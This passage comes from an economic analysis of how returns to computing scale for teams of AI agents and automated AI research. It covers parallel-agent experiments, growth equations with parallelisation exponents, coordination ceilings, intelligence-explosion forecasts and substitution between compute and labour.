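|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, games solved | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.88 |
| One team, games solved | 4.6% | 8.0% | 1.08 |

A team of five solved as many games as 33 separate agents. The team's scaling exponent is slightly above 1, but the estimate is based on 23 successes in 500 attempts with three agents and 40 in 500 with five, so the true figure could easily be 0.7 or 1.5. All 40 successes came from four games.

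The exponent also depends on how the buyer measures K. The team of five produced about 24 million tokens of text, three times as many as the team of three. When K is measured in tokens, ε is 0.50, so a buyer that pays by the token faces clearly sublinear returns, even though returns in the same experiment look superlinear when K is measured in agents.

### Dividing one program among agents

In the experiments so far, every agent worked on the whole task. A buyer can also give each agent its own part, which works well only if the parts fit together. Suppose a shop's software fails to apply a discount. If one agent fixes this in the pricing module and another in the checkout module, each fix works alone, but together they apply the discount twice.

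Li, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization*, calculate how much of the agents' progress can be kept despite such conflicts. They represent each module as a point and draw a line between two modules if any test of the software depends on both. They then colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour, which means that edits to modules of the same colour cannot interfere with each other. If there are k colours, at least one colour accounts for at least 1/k of the total improvement, so a coordinator can apply that colour's edits and discard the rest.

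They also prove a slightly stronger guarantee of 1/χ_f, where the fractional chromatic number χ_f is sometimes smaller than k. For five modules in a ring, k is 3 and χ_f is 2.5, so the guarantee rises from a third to two fifths. They prove that no way of choosing among the same edits can guarantee more.

The returns to more agents therefore depend on how the program grows. If two colours are enough at any size, a hundred equally useful edits will produce at least fifty edits' worth of progress, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of agents. If every module interacts with every other, the guaranteed progress from a hundred edits is no more than one edit's worth.

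In a test with small three-module programs, two agents' edits conflicted in 11 of 28 runs. Applying all the edits never produced a working program in those 11 runs, while the colouring method worked in all 28. But a single agent also succeeded in all 28, at about a quarter of the input cost with the cheaper of the two models tested.

Parallel work was more useful on larger programs, each with five bugs per module:

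| Modules | One agent, minutes | Parallel agents, minutes | Speedup if tests are instant | Speedup if each round of tests takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.43 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 9.2 | 4.5 | 2.05 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 15.3 | 4.1 | 3.69 | 1.32 |

The parallel agents cost about twice as much as one agent at every size, and at 32 modules they save 11 minutes. Slow tests act like the serial part in Amdahl's law and remove most of the speedup. Li and colleagues calculated these times from the length of each agent's work, assuming that all agents start at once, so real systems may be slower.

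### Why the exponents differ

Agents that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two agents' answers is ρ, then N agents provide as much independent evidence as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

agents whose answers are unrelated. This is Amdahl's law again, with ρ in place of the serial share, and it has a ceiling of 1/ρ. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.7 between copies of one model, which puts the ceiling at 1.4. Going from 5 copies to 40 left accuracy between 66% and 70%. Mixing two different models raised the effective number from 1.4 to about 2.3.

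Discussion can increase the correlation between agents' answers. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 agents answer questions and then revise their answers. On hard arithmetic problems, 30 agents that saw one another's answers produced only about as much variety as 1.8 independent agents would. The figure was about 6 when agents saw only their own earlier answers. Tests with at most five agents predicted the results for up to 30 with an average error of no more than 12%, so a buyer can detect this kind of limit with a small, inexpensive test.

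These results apply to agents that settle on an answer by voting. If a reliable checker can grade every attempt, only one agent needs to have the right idea, and the others can copy it. Park and colleagues' agent teams had such a checker in the puzzle games, where it is obvious when a player completes a level. On a set of programming tasks without a reliable way to rank partial solutions, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts.

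In the Kaggle results, a system that graded its own work on eight GPUs reached a percentile rank of 56.8 after 24 hours, the same as one GPU with a hidden, consistent test. The eight-GPU system then made no progress over the next two days, probably because lucky or faulty grades led it to keep building on solutions that only seemed good. A buyer in this position would gain more from a better test than from seven more GPUs.

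Sharing results matters about as much. After 72 hours, eight GPUs reached 76.0 with the shared collection and 65.2 without it. The lower figure is close to the 63.5 reached by a single GPU that could build on its own earlier solutions.

But sharing can also lead every agent to try the same approach. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had four agents speed up GPU programs. Sharing experience made the final program faster in five of seven cases, but 13% and 31% slower in the other two. When the agents also had different specialised roles, they did best in all seven. Each result comes from a single comparison, so the differences may partly be luck.

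### Longer runs and larger budgets

Several well-known experiments measure how agents' results change as spending grows, but don't separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of giving them more time. The difference between the two can be large. In the network classification task, Wang and colleagues found that doubling an agent's time from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, an ε of 0.02. Spending the same amount on a second agent for 6 hours raised the score by 5.4 points, an ε of about 0.14.

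Long runs may stall because agents hold on to their old ideas. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave one agent, four separate agents and a team of four the same total budget on four tasks. This design compares ways to divide a budget, so it gives little evidence about the value of a larger one. Four separate agents beat one agent on three of the tasks. For example, they scored 21% higher in a programming contest, but they did no better at improving the training of a small language model.

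During the second half of the budget, the four separate agents improved their contest score by only 1.2%, an ε of about 0.02. As the agents' histories grew, they made smaller changes and reasoned less. The researchers then had the team "forget" three times, keeping only its best solution and restarting from it. This team improved by 6.6% over the second half of its budget, an ε of about 0.09, and finished ahead of the other arrangements on all four tasks. In a direct comparison, a stalled team that continued as before gained 1.4% for $24.67, while one that forgot gained 9.2% for $15.32. The gains varied widely over only three repetitions, but they suggest that earlier curves were flat partly because of how people ran the agents.

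The largest budgets have gone to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. In one version, contestants try to reach a set accuracy in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, and the agents relied heavily on ideas that human contestants had published. When told to produce new ideas, the agents could not improve on the baseline. Nobody repeated the experiment with half as many chips, so these totals do not give an exponent.

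Prime Intellect's later *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives a rough estimate of ε. In its experiment, 18 models worked on the same contest without internet access, each run using eight H200s. Claude Fable 5 reduced the number of training steps from 3,290 to 3,010 after one day (280 saved) and to 2,726 after 8.7 days (564 saved). This implies an ε of 0.32 if value is proportional to steps saved, but only 0.05 if it is proportional to training speed. Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps after a day, and the company continued only the most promising runs, so comparisons between models are less certain than the progress within this run.

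To compare agents with people, a researcher needs both curves in dollars. The budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement is the agent's "expenditure horizon". Agents achieve more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it. Prime Intellect mentions one such comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which gave six agents up to five days and $10,000 each on another version of the speedrun. The best agents of mid-2026 stayed ahead of people there only up to a few thousand dollars. The horizon is sensitive to the assumed cost of human work, and falls if that cost is lower. Because the horizon combines the costs of thinking, experiments and time, a buyer cannot use it to decide whether to run more agents or the same agents for longer.

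### Whether returns fall faster for agents than for people

An expenditure horizon exists only if agents start out cheaper than people and then improve more slowly. Cunningham argues that this is the usual pattern, because agents tend either to do a task cheaply or to be unable to do it at all. He distinguishes three versions of the claim: agents have a lower ε than people at every level of spending, they have a lower ceiling than people, or every task is either cheaper for agents or impossible for them at any price.

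The version of the claim about impossible tasks fits the newest results worst. In one of Park and colleagues' puzzle games, 64 agents working alone all failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. What agents can do at a high price therefore depends on how the buyer organises them, and a researcher who had tested only single agents would have concluded that the model could not solve the game.

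The evidence for a ceiling has weakened since May, when the speedrun agents still depended on human ideas. By August, Claude Fable 5 had closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record of 2,600 steps, and it was still improving after a week. But Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. The winning ideas resembled published ones, which the models may have learned in training. Agents could still have a lower ceiling on problems where nobody has published the useful ideas.

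The claim about ε is the most plausible of the three and matters most for investment. The finite horizons on the speedrun support it, as do the nearly flat second halves of the runs by Tan and colleagues. However, forgetting raised the exponent in those runs from about 0.02 to 0.09 without a better model, and teams of ten had about twice the exponent of separate agents. Most of these experiments also lack a human curve for comparison. A buyer that estimates ε from a single long-running agent will probably underestimate how much it could gain from more machines, at least on tasks with a reliable checker.

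## Research: duplicated work and a possible ceiling on parallel effort

Many of the tasks in those experiments were research problems, in which making the same discovery twice adds nothing. Duplication could become a much bigger problem, because a company may soon be able to run enormous numbers of AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. AI models each used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an 8-hour limit, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost no more to run than today's systems.

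### The standard growth equation

Economists usually model technological progress with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, which for AI research can mean how efficiently software uses hardware. E is the number of researchers working at the same time, and θ is a constant. The parallelisation exponent, λ, determines how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. If β is 0.5, the same team makes progress 29% more slowly once A has doubled.

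If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 41%, and doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers. Suppose a company replaces 2,000 human researchers with 20 million equally good AI researchers, and that its software currently doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months.

| λ | Growth rate after researchers double | Growth rate with 10,000 times as many | Time to the next doubling of efficiency |
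|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.07 | × 2.5 | 8 weeks |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 100 | 33 hours |
| 0.7 | × 1.62 | × 630 | 5 hours |
| 1 | × 2 | × 10,000 | 20 minutes |
| 1.4 | × 2.64 | × 400,000 | 30 seconds |

If a company's profit is proportional to the speed of progress, its returns exponent ε equals λ. A company that keeps the larger team for many years may care more about the level its technology reaches. Because the extra progress accumulates, doubling the team multiplies that level by 2^(λ/β) in the long run. With λ and β both at 0.5, the level is eventually twice what the smaller team would have reached, although the growth rate initially rises by only 41%.

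### Estimates of λ

Researchers know little about λ because steady growth reveals only the ratio λ/β. Suppose the number of researchers in a field and the efficiency of its software both grow by 10% a year. The additional researchers then exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which implies that λ equals β. But both could be 0.2 or both could be 1, and telling these cases apart requires a sudden change in the number of researchers.

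Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate both exponents for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They start from a wide range of plausible exponents and narrow it with data, using the number of published papers to measure effort and one average growth rate per field to measure progress. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β.

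A λ of 1.4 would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, because they help each other so much. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to limited data, though they hope the ratio is more reliable than either exponent.

Forecasters have mostly had to assume a value for λ. In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a discussion of a 2023 forecast by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, one participant estimates that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 adds two years. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later forecast by Davidson and Houlden, objects that it does not justify its estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labour. The experiments with teams of AI agents come closer to measuring λ because they hold time fixed, but they involve at most a hundred agents and measure scores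 instead of technological progress.

λ may also change with the number of researchers. Suppose a field has 100 equally useful experiments to do this month. If researchers pick them at random, like the darts on Scherer's board, the local value of λ is 0.95 with 10 researchers, 0.58 with 100 and 0.16 with 300. If a manager assigns the experiments, λ is 1 up to 100 researchers and 0 beyond that. An estimate from a small team would be far too high for a large one in either case.

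Hiring may push estimates the other way. A field that doubles in size probably takes in less able people, which makes parallel work look less productive than it is. A company that runs AI researchers can avoid this drop in ability by copying its best one as many times as its hardware allows.

### When automated research accelerates

Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers. In the simplest model, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ/β, which researchers call r, is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

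Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later two doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would occur within 8 months. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but the difficulty grows faster than the number of AIs only in the first. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

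To estimate r from history, researchers compare how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* does this for several kinds of software, and Forethought lists the central estimates:

| Field | Measure of effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | Number of authors | 1.1 |
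| Computer vision | Number of authors | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Number of authors | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Number of authors | 3.5 |

Epoch AI trusts the chess estimate most because Stockfish's developers measure how many Elo points each update adds. Epoch AI converts these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. For each of the other fields, it had only one average growth rate. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. None of the other estimates is clearly above 1. For the whole US economy, estimates of r are only 0.25 to 0.32.

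Newer estimates of r for AI also fall on both sides of 1. Using paper counts, Ho and Whitfill get central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but only the 90% interval for language models (1.1 to 3.2) is entirely above 1. The growth rates they collect for OpenAI's staff and computing imply an r of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues get about 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

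Forethought argues for a higher range of 1 to 4, because most measurements miss both entirely new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. It then cuts this to between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware stops growing, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments each year and could pick the easiest ideas at each new scale. It is unclear how much scarce computing would hold back experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) get conflicting answers from two analyses of the same data.

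These estimates are for fully automated research. While people still do part of the work, acceleration also depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if those 16 points made its researchers four times as productive, as staff reported in a survey, productivity would have risen by only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they expect the productivity gain per point to keep rising.

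The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. With a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, Chan and colleagues find that each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, the same method gives about 44 months.

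### A limit that more researchers cannot overcome

In the standard equation, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast as long as λ is positive. A lower λ only raises the number needed. Suppose the productivity of Trammell's robot factory grows by 5% a year, so that it doubles in 14 years. If λ is 0.5, the equation implies that about 500 billion times as many engineers could double it in ten minutes. No real team could do this, because the rounds of testing would still take time.

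Trammell therefore proposes that effective research inputs depend on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the parallelisation technology available to divide, coordinate and recombine their work. A simplified version replaces E in the standard equation with

min(R, P)

where R is the number of researchers a company can run and P is the number that its current tools can keep usefully busy. Once R exceeds P, additional researchers contribute nothing. Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example of parallelisation technology, since good coordination lets one project use more computing at once. Ho and Whitfill describe an earlier version of the idea in which the limit is gradual, so that adding researchers helps less and less unless the technology also advances. They note that its parameters are harder to estimate than those of the standard equation.

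P rises as technology improves, so the ceiling need not stop progress. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the conventional result holds, and an r above 1 leads to an explosion. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

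A numerical example shows how narrow the range between these outcomes can be. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.35. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but keeping the growth rate constant takes only 1.62 times as many as before. If P limits progress from the start and the first doubling takes six months, the later ones depend on how fast P rises:

| Rise in P with each doubling of efficiency | Result | Length of the tenth doubling |
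|---|---|---|
| × 2 | Explosion at the conventional speed | 2.4 months |
| × 1.8 | Slower explosion | 3.8 months |
| × 1.62 | Steady exponential growth | 6 months |
| × 1.4 | Growth slows down | 11.7 months |

Steady growth could still be very fast. If automation began by multiplying the number of usefully employed researchers by 100, progress would be ten times faster from then on.

Under this model, an estimate of r below 1 still rules out an explosion from improvements in software alone, with or without a ceiling. If r is above 1, the outcome also depends on how fast P rises. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than a shortage of parallelisation technology. If so, research rarely reached the ceiling, and historical data contain almost no information about it.

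### Serial experiments and coordination

No company could run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, however many chips it had. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter is a single bit. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage needed to hold them all.

Many of a company's choices about which experiments to run depend on earlier results. Suppose a new training method requires three decisions, each with ten options, and the best option at each stage depends on the one chosen before. With ten machines, the company can test one stage a week and finish in three weeks. To finish in one week, it would have to test all 1,000 combinations at once, which would take 1,000 machines. A hundred times as many machines therefore make the research three times faster, an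 ε of 0.24.

Each experiment also has its own span. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a researcher whose next idea depends on the finished model has to wait. With more computing, a company can run more of these sequences at once, but shortening any one of them takes a technical advance, such as faster chips.

Trammell identifies coordination as the other bottleneck. A million AI researchers would have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, divide themselves among promising directions and combine what they find. If each writes a one-page report every day, an AI that reads one page a second needs more than 11 days to read a single day's reports. Better summaries would help, but someone has to invent a way of summarising that keeps the few results that matter. Raising P is therefore a research problem too, and only so many researchers can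 work on it at once.

### How an experiment could find the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the NanoGPT training program more efficient, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. A larger group may achieve less per agent because its members duplicate each other's work or because it has already used up the easy ideas, and these two kinds of diminishing returns are difficult to separate.

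Running agents from different starting points can separate λ from β. Suppose 10 agents improve a program's efficiency by 4% in a day, and 100 agents starting from the same program improve it by 8%. This implies that λ is about 0.30. If 10 agents starting from a program that is already twice as efficient improve it by only 3% in a day, then β is about 0.42 and r is about 0.7. The period has to be short enough that even the largest group does not exhaust the easy ideas.

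If 1,000 agents achieved only 8.5% from the original program, λ would have fallen to 0.03 between 100 and 1,000 agents, and the ceiling would be close. The researchers could then repeat the test with better tools for sharing results. If the 1,000 agents achieved 14%, the tools would have raised the ceiling. Trammell is especially interested in this effect because the three cases depend on how quickly the ceiling rises.

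### Whether AI researchers would escape the limit

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell agrees that new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects the change from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But the number of AI researchers could keep growing after the jump, so it might still reach the new ceiling.

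Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than any human team, since they can alter artificial neural networks much more freely than brains. AI researchers also won't leave to found competing companies, which could reduce duplication between firms.

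Like Hanson's ems, AI researchers could also run faster instead of growing in number. Suppose a company has enough hardware for 20 million researchers at normal speed, and the hardware each one needs rises in proportion to its speed. The company could instead run 200,000 researchers 100 times as fast. If λ is 0.5, the smaller group makes progress ten times faster because it duplicates less work, and this advantage grows as λ falls. If the company's tools can coordinate only 200,000 researchers, the advantage is a hundredfold.

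But by Amdahl's law, researchers who spend half their time waiting for training runs could at most double their pace by thinking faster. Forethought considered this limit before Trammell wrote. It suggests that training runs could become shorter. For example, if algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut its runs to a third of their length and still have a tenfold gain left for training a better model. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no long training run. Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

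If the first run took two months and each later one took 30% less time than the one before, any number of runs would fit into seven months. But that would require repeatedly shortening the sequence of steps in a run, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go. Trammell could accept that runs will become shorter, so the disagreement is about whether they can shorten fast enough to keep up with the growing number of researchers.

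More capable researchers might raise the limit in another way, by making discoveries that no number of less capable ones could make. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the amount of AI labour from its capability, α, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the research AI can take on. Even with unlimited computing, research output cannot exceed the output of the human researchers alone multiplied by

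(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily AI labour and human labour substitute for each other. With the paper's value of 0.61 for σ, the maximum is about 6 times the human output when α is 0.5, about 370 times when α is 0.9, and about 130,000 times when α is 0.99. This ceiling comes from work that AI cannot yet do, not from limits on parallel work. For a company buying machines, though, the effect is similar, since more hardware of the same kind cannot raise it but a better model can.

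These replies make it likely that AI research teams could be much larger than human ones before extra members become useless. They are weaker evidence that the ceiling would rise as fast as the number of researchers, which an explosion at the conventional speed requires.

### What a company should buy at the ceiling

Suppose the forecasting firm uses its machines to run AI researchers that look for better forecasting methods. As before, 1,000 machines produce $10 million of value a year and ε is 0.5, but the firm's tools can coordinate at most 2,000 machines.

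| Yearly cost of a machine | Best stock without a ceiling | Best stock with the ceiling | Spending with the ceiling | Yearly gain from raising the ceiling to 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $5 million | none |
| $2,500 | 4,000 | 2,000 | $5 million | $0.9 million |
| $1,000 | 25,000 | 2,000 | $2 million | $3.9 million |

At a price of $5,000, the ceiling has no effect, and the firm would have no reason to suspect it exists. At $1,000, the firm should own 2,000 machines instead of 25,000, because more machines would add nothing to this research. Any further fall in the price reduces its spending by the same proportion. Better coordination tools, worthless to the firm at the higher price, are now worth up to $3.9 million a year.

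Faster chips also become more valuable. If the research consists entirely of computation, machines that run twice as fast double its pace. Below the ceiling, four times as many ordinary machines would also double the pace, so the firm should never pay more than four times the ordinary price for a fast machine. At the ceiling, extra ordinary machines don't help, so a fast one can be worth more than that. For example, when ordinary machines cost $1,000 a year, 2,000 fast ones are worth buying at up to about $8,000 each.

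The ceiling also makes spending a misleading guide to returns. The true value of ε is 0.5 just below 2,000 machines and zero just above. But at $1,000 a machine, the firm spends 14% of the value it gets, so an economist who inferred ε from its spending would estimate 0.14.

A firm with several unrelated research problems can use more hardware, because each problem has its own ceiling. If it has 20 problems that can each use up to 2,000 machines, it could use 40,000. If the firm has only one problem and expects better coordination tools in two years, it should usually wait to buy the extra machines, since they wouldn't help the research until then and will probably get cheaper.

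## Superlinear returns and the inputs that limit them

A company whose research has reached a ceiling can still get superlinear returns from its chips, because it can train a better AI model once and run more copies of it. Epoch AI calls this property "train once, deploy many".

AI companies train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, although running one copy takes only a few dozen. They can justify training on this scale because every copy benefits from the same training run. A hospital that wants twice as many surgeons has to pay for twice as much training, which limits how much it can spend on training each surgeon.

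### Train once, deploy many

Epoch AI derives the size of the effect from two assumptions. The first is that running twice as many copies of the same model produces twice as much output. The second is the trade-off that determined how AI companies should split their chips between training and running models. If a company uses x times as much computation for training, it can divide the computation it uses to run the model by x^α and get the same output.

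Suppose the company uses T units of computation for training and I units for running. If it cut training to a single unit, it would have to multiply running by T^α to keep its output the same. Its output therefore equals what it would get from one unit of training and I × T^α units of running, which by the first assumption is proportional to

I × T^α

Doubling the chips doubles both T and I, so output grows by a factor of 2^(1+α), and ε is 1 + α. Epoch AI's example has an α of 1 and starts with 10^26 operations for each activity:

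| Training (10^26 operations) | Running (10^26 operations) | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Companies can trade training compute against inference compute in several ways. To reduce inference compute, they can train a small model for longer than would minimize training compute, or train it on a larger model's answers. To reduce training compute, they can have a less trained model reason at length, or have it produce many answers and check them. These methods usually work over a few factors of ten. This limited range is enough for the argument because a company that doubles both training and inference keeps the ratio between them fixed.

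If α is 1 and a model now uses a thousand times the minimum computation needed per unit of output, training computation can double about ten times before further training stops helping. After that, more chips can only run more copies of the model, so returns are linear.

Economists have long made a similar argument about ideas. A country with twice as many people and machines can produce twice as much with its existing methods. It also has twice as many researchers, and every factory can use a better method once a researcher finds it. Epoch AI considers the argument stronger for AI, because AI systems benefit from both innovation and copying, while human workers benefit only from innovation. A company can also gain more from a trained model, which it can keep to itself, than from an idea its rivals can read about.

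*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that, across the AI industry, the efficiency of running models improves about tenfold a year and the computation available for running them grows at least 2.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these gains would increase AI research effort about 25-fold a year. Part of the tenfold gain comes from better algorithms, so the 25-fold figure overstates the returns to chips alone.

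### What the extra output is worth

Epoch AI's result assumes that prices stay the same. A company that quadruples its output may have to cut its price to sell it all. If e is the price elasticity of demand for the output, revenue grows in proportion to output raised to the power 1 − 1/e, so the exponent for revenue is

ε = (1 + α) × (1 − 1/e)

| Price elasticity of demand | ε for revenue, if α is 1 |
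|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 |
| no effect on price | 2 |

Revenue therefore grows superlinearly only if e is above 2. At the short-run estimate for language models, which is just above 1, revenue would stay almost flat even if output quadrupled. But a company with a small share of the market faces a much higher elasticity than the market as a whole, because it can take customers from its rivals. So superlinear returns are more plausible for one company that expands alone than for an industry that expands together.

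### Easy and hard substitution

Other inputs, as well as demand, may grow more slowly than the supply of chips. A shortage of an input matters less when computing can easily replace it. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which a buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company with a σ of 0.5 will use about 1.4 times as much computing per worker, and one with a σ of 2 will use four times as much.

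With computing K and labour L equally important at the start, a standard formula for output is

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ equals 1, F is the square root of K × L. The table starts from one unit of each input and increases only computing:

| σ | Output with 10 times the computing | Output with 100 times the computing | ε at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
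| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 0.91 |

With a σ of 0.5, output can never quite double, however much computing the company adds. With a σ of 2, computing gradually takes over the work of labour and ε approaches 1. In this formula, ε never exceeds 1, because labour stays fixed and doubling both inputs only doubles output.

Suppose the company also benefits from training once and deploying many times, so that its output is F squared and each exponent doubles. With ten times the original computing, ε is 1.5 if σ is 2, but only 0.18 if σ is 0.5. So a company can have strongly increasing returns to scale and still gain little from more chips.

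### Evidence from four AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ between computing and human researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compare each company's research computing per employee with its wages relative to the price of renting GPUs. When relative wages were 1% higher, companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee, so σ is about 2.6. Computing became much cheaper over the period, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. If computing had been a poor substitute for researchers, the share spent on researchers would have grown instead.

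Their second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, so it measures computing by the number of such experiments a company can run. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments cannot replace each other at all.

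The results differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. When a company spends a growing share of its budget on computing, the first specification implies that it is switching to an input that has become cheap, while the second implies that it is paying more for an essential input.

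We can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research, but the gap between them shows that outsiders know little about the true ratio.

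The first estimate of σ is also sensitive to the choice of data and price measure. It falls to 1.5 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, whereas the first estimate is above it.

When research is fully automated and hardware is fixed, a σ above 1 means that progress accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

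A company that buys more chips is in a better position, since chips can both run AI researchers and carry out their experiments. If it doubles both, a low σ does no harm. Under the second specification, however, this holds only if the company keeps its largest model the same size. If it also doubles the computation used for training, each full-size experiment takes twice as much computing, so the company can run no more of them than before. With a σ near zero, the additional AI researchers would then achieve almost nothing. The company therefore may not get the full benefit of both a larger model and faster research from its new chips.

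### An economy that can do all essential work with computing

These limits come from work that computing cannot replace. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can eventually do any work, given enough computation. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts. Output can keep growing without more supplementary work. If bottleneck work doesn't grow as well, its price rises without limit.

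Restrepo proves that such an economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, and that output then grows linearly with computing. Suppose output is the square root of planning times building. A hundred people do the building, and machines can at first only plan. Later, machines learn to build as well, and one machine does as much of either job as one person. The economy then divides the combined work of people and machines equally between the two jobs:

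| Machines | Output if only people can build | Output if machines can do both | ε if machines can do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 200 | 250 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,050 | 0.99 |

When only people can build, the marginal value of a machine falls towards zero. When machines can do both jobs, it stays at half a unit of output, and ε rises towards 1 as human work becomes a small part of the total. In that case, the economy should keep adding machines as long as each one costs less than half a unit.

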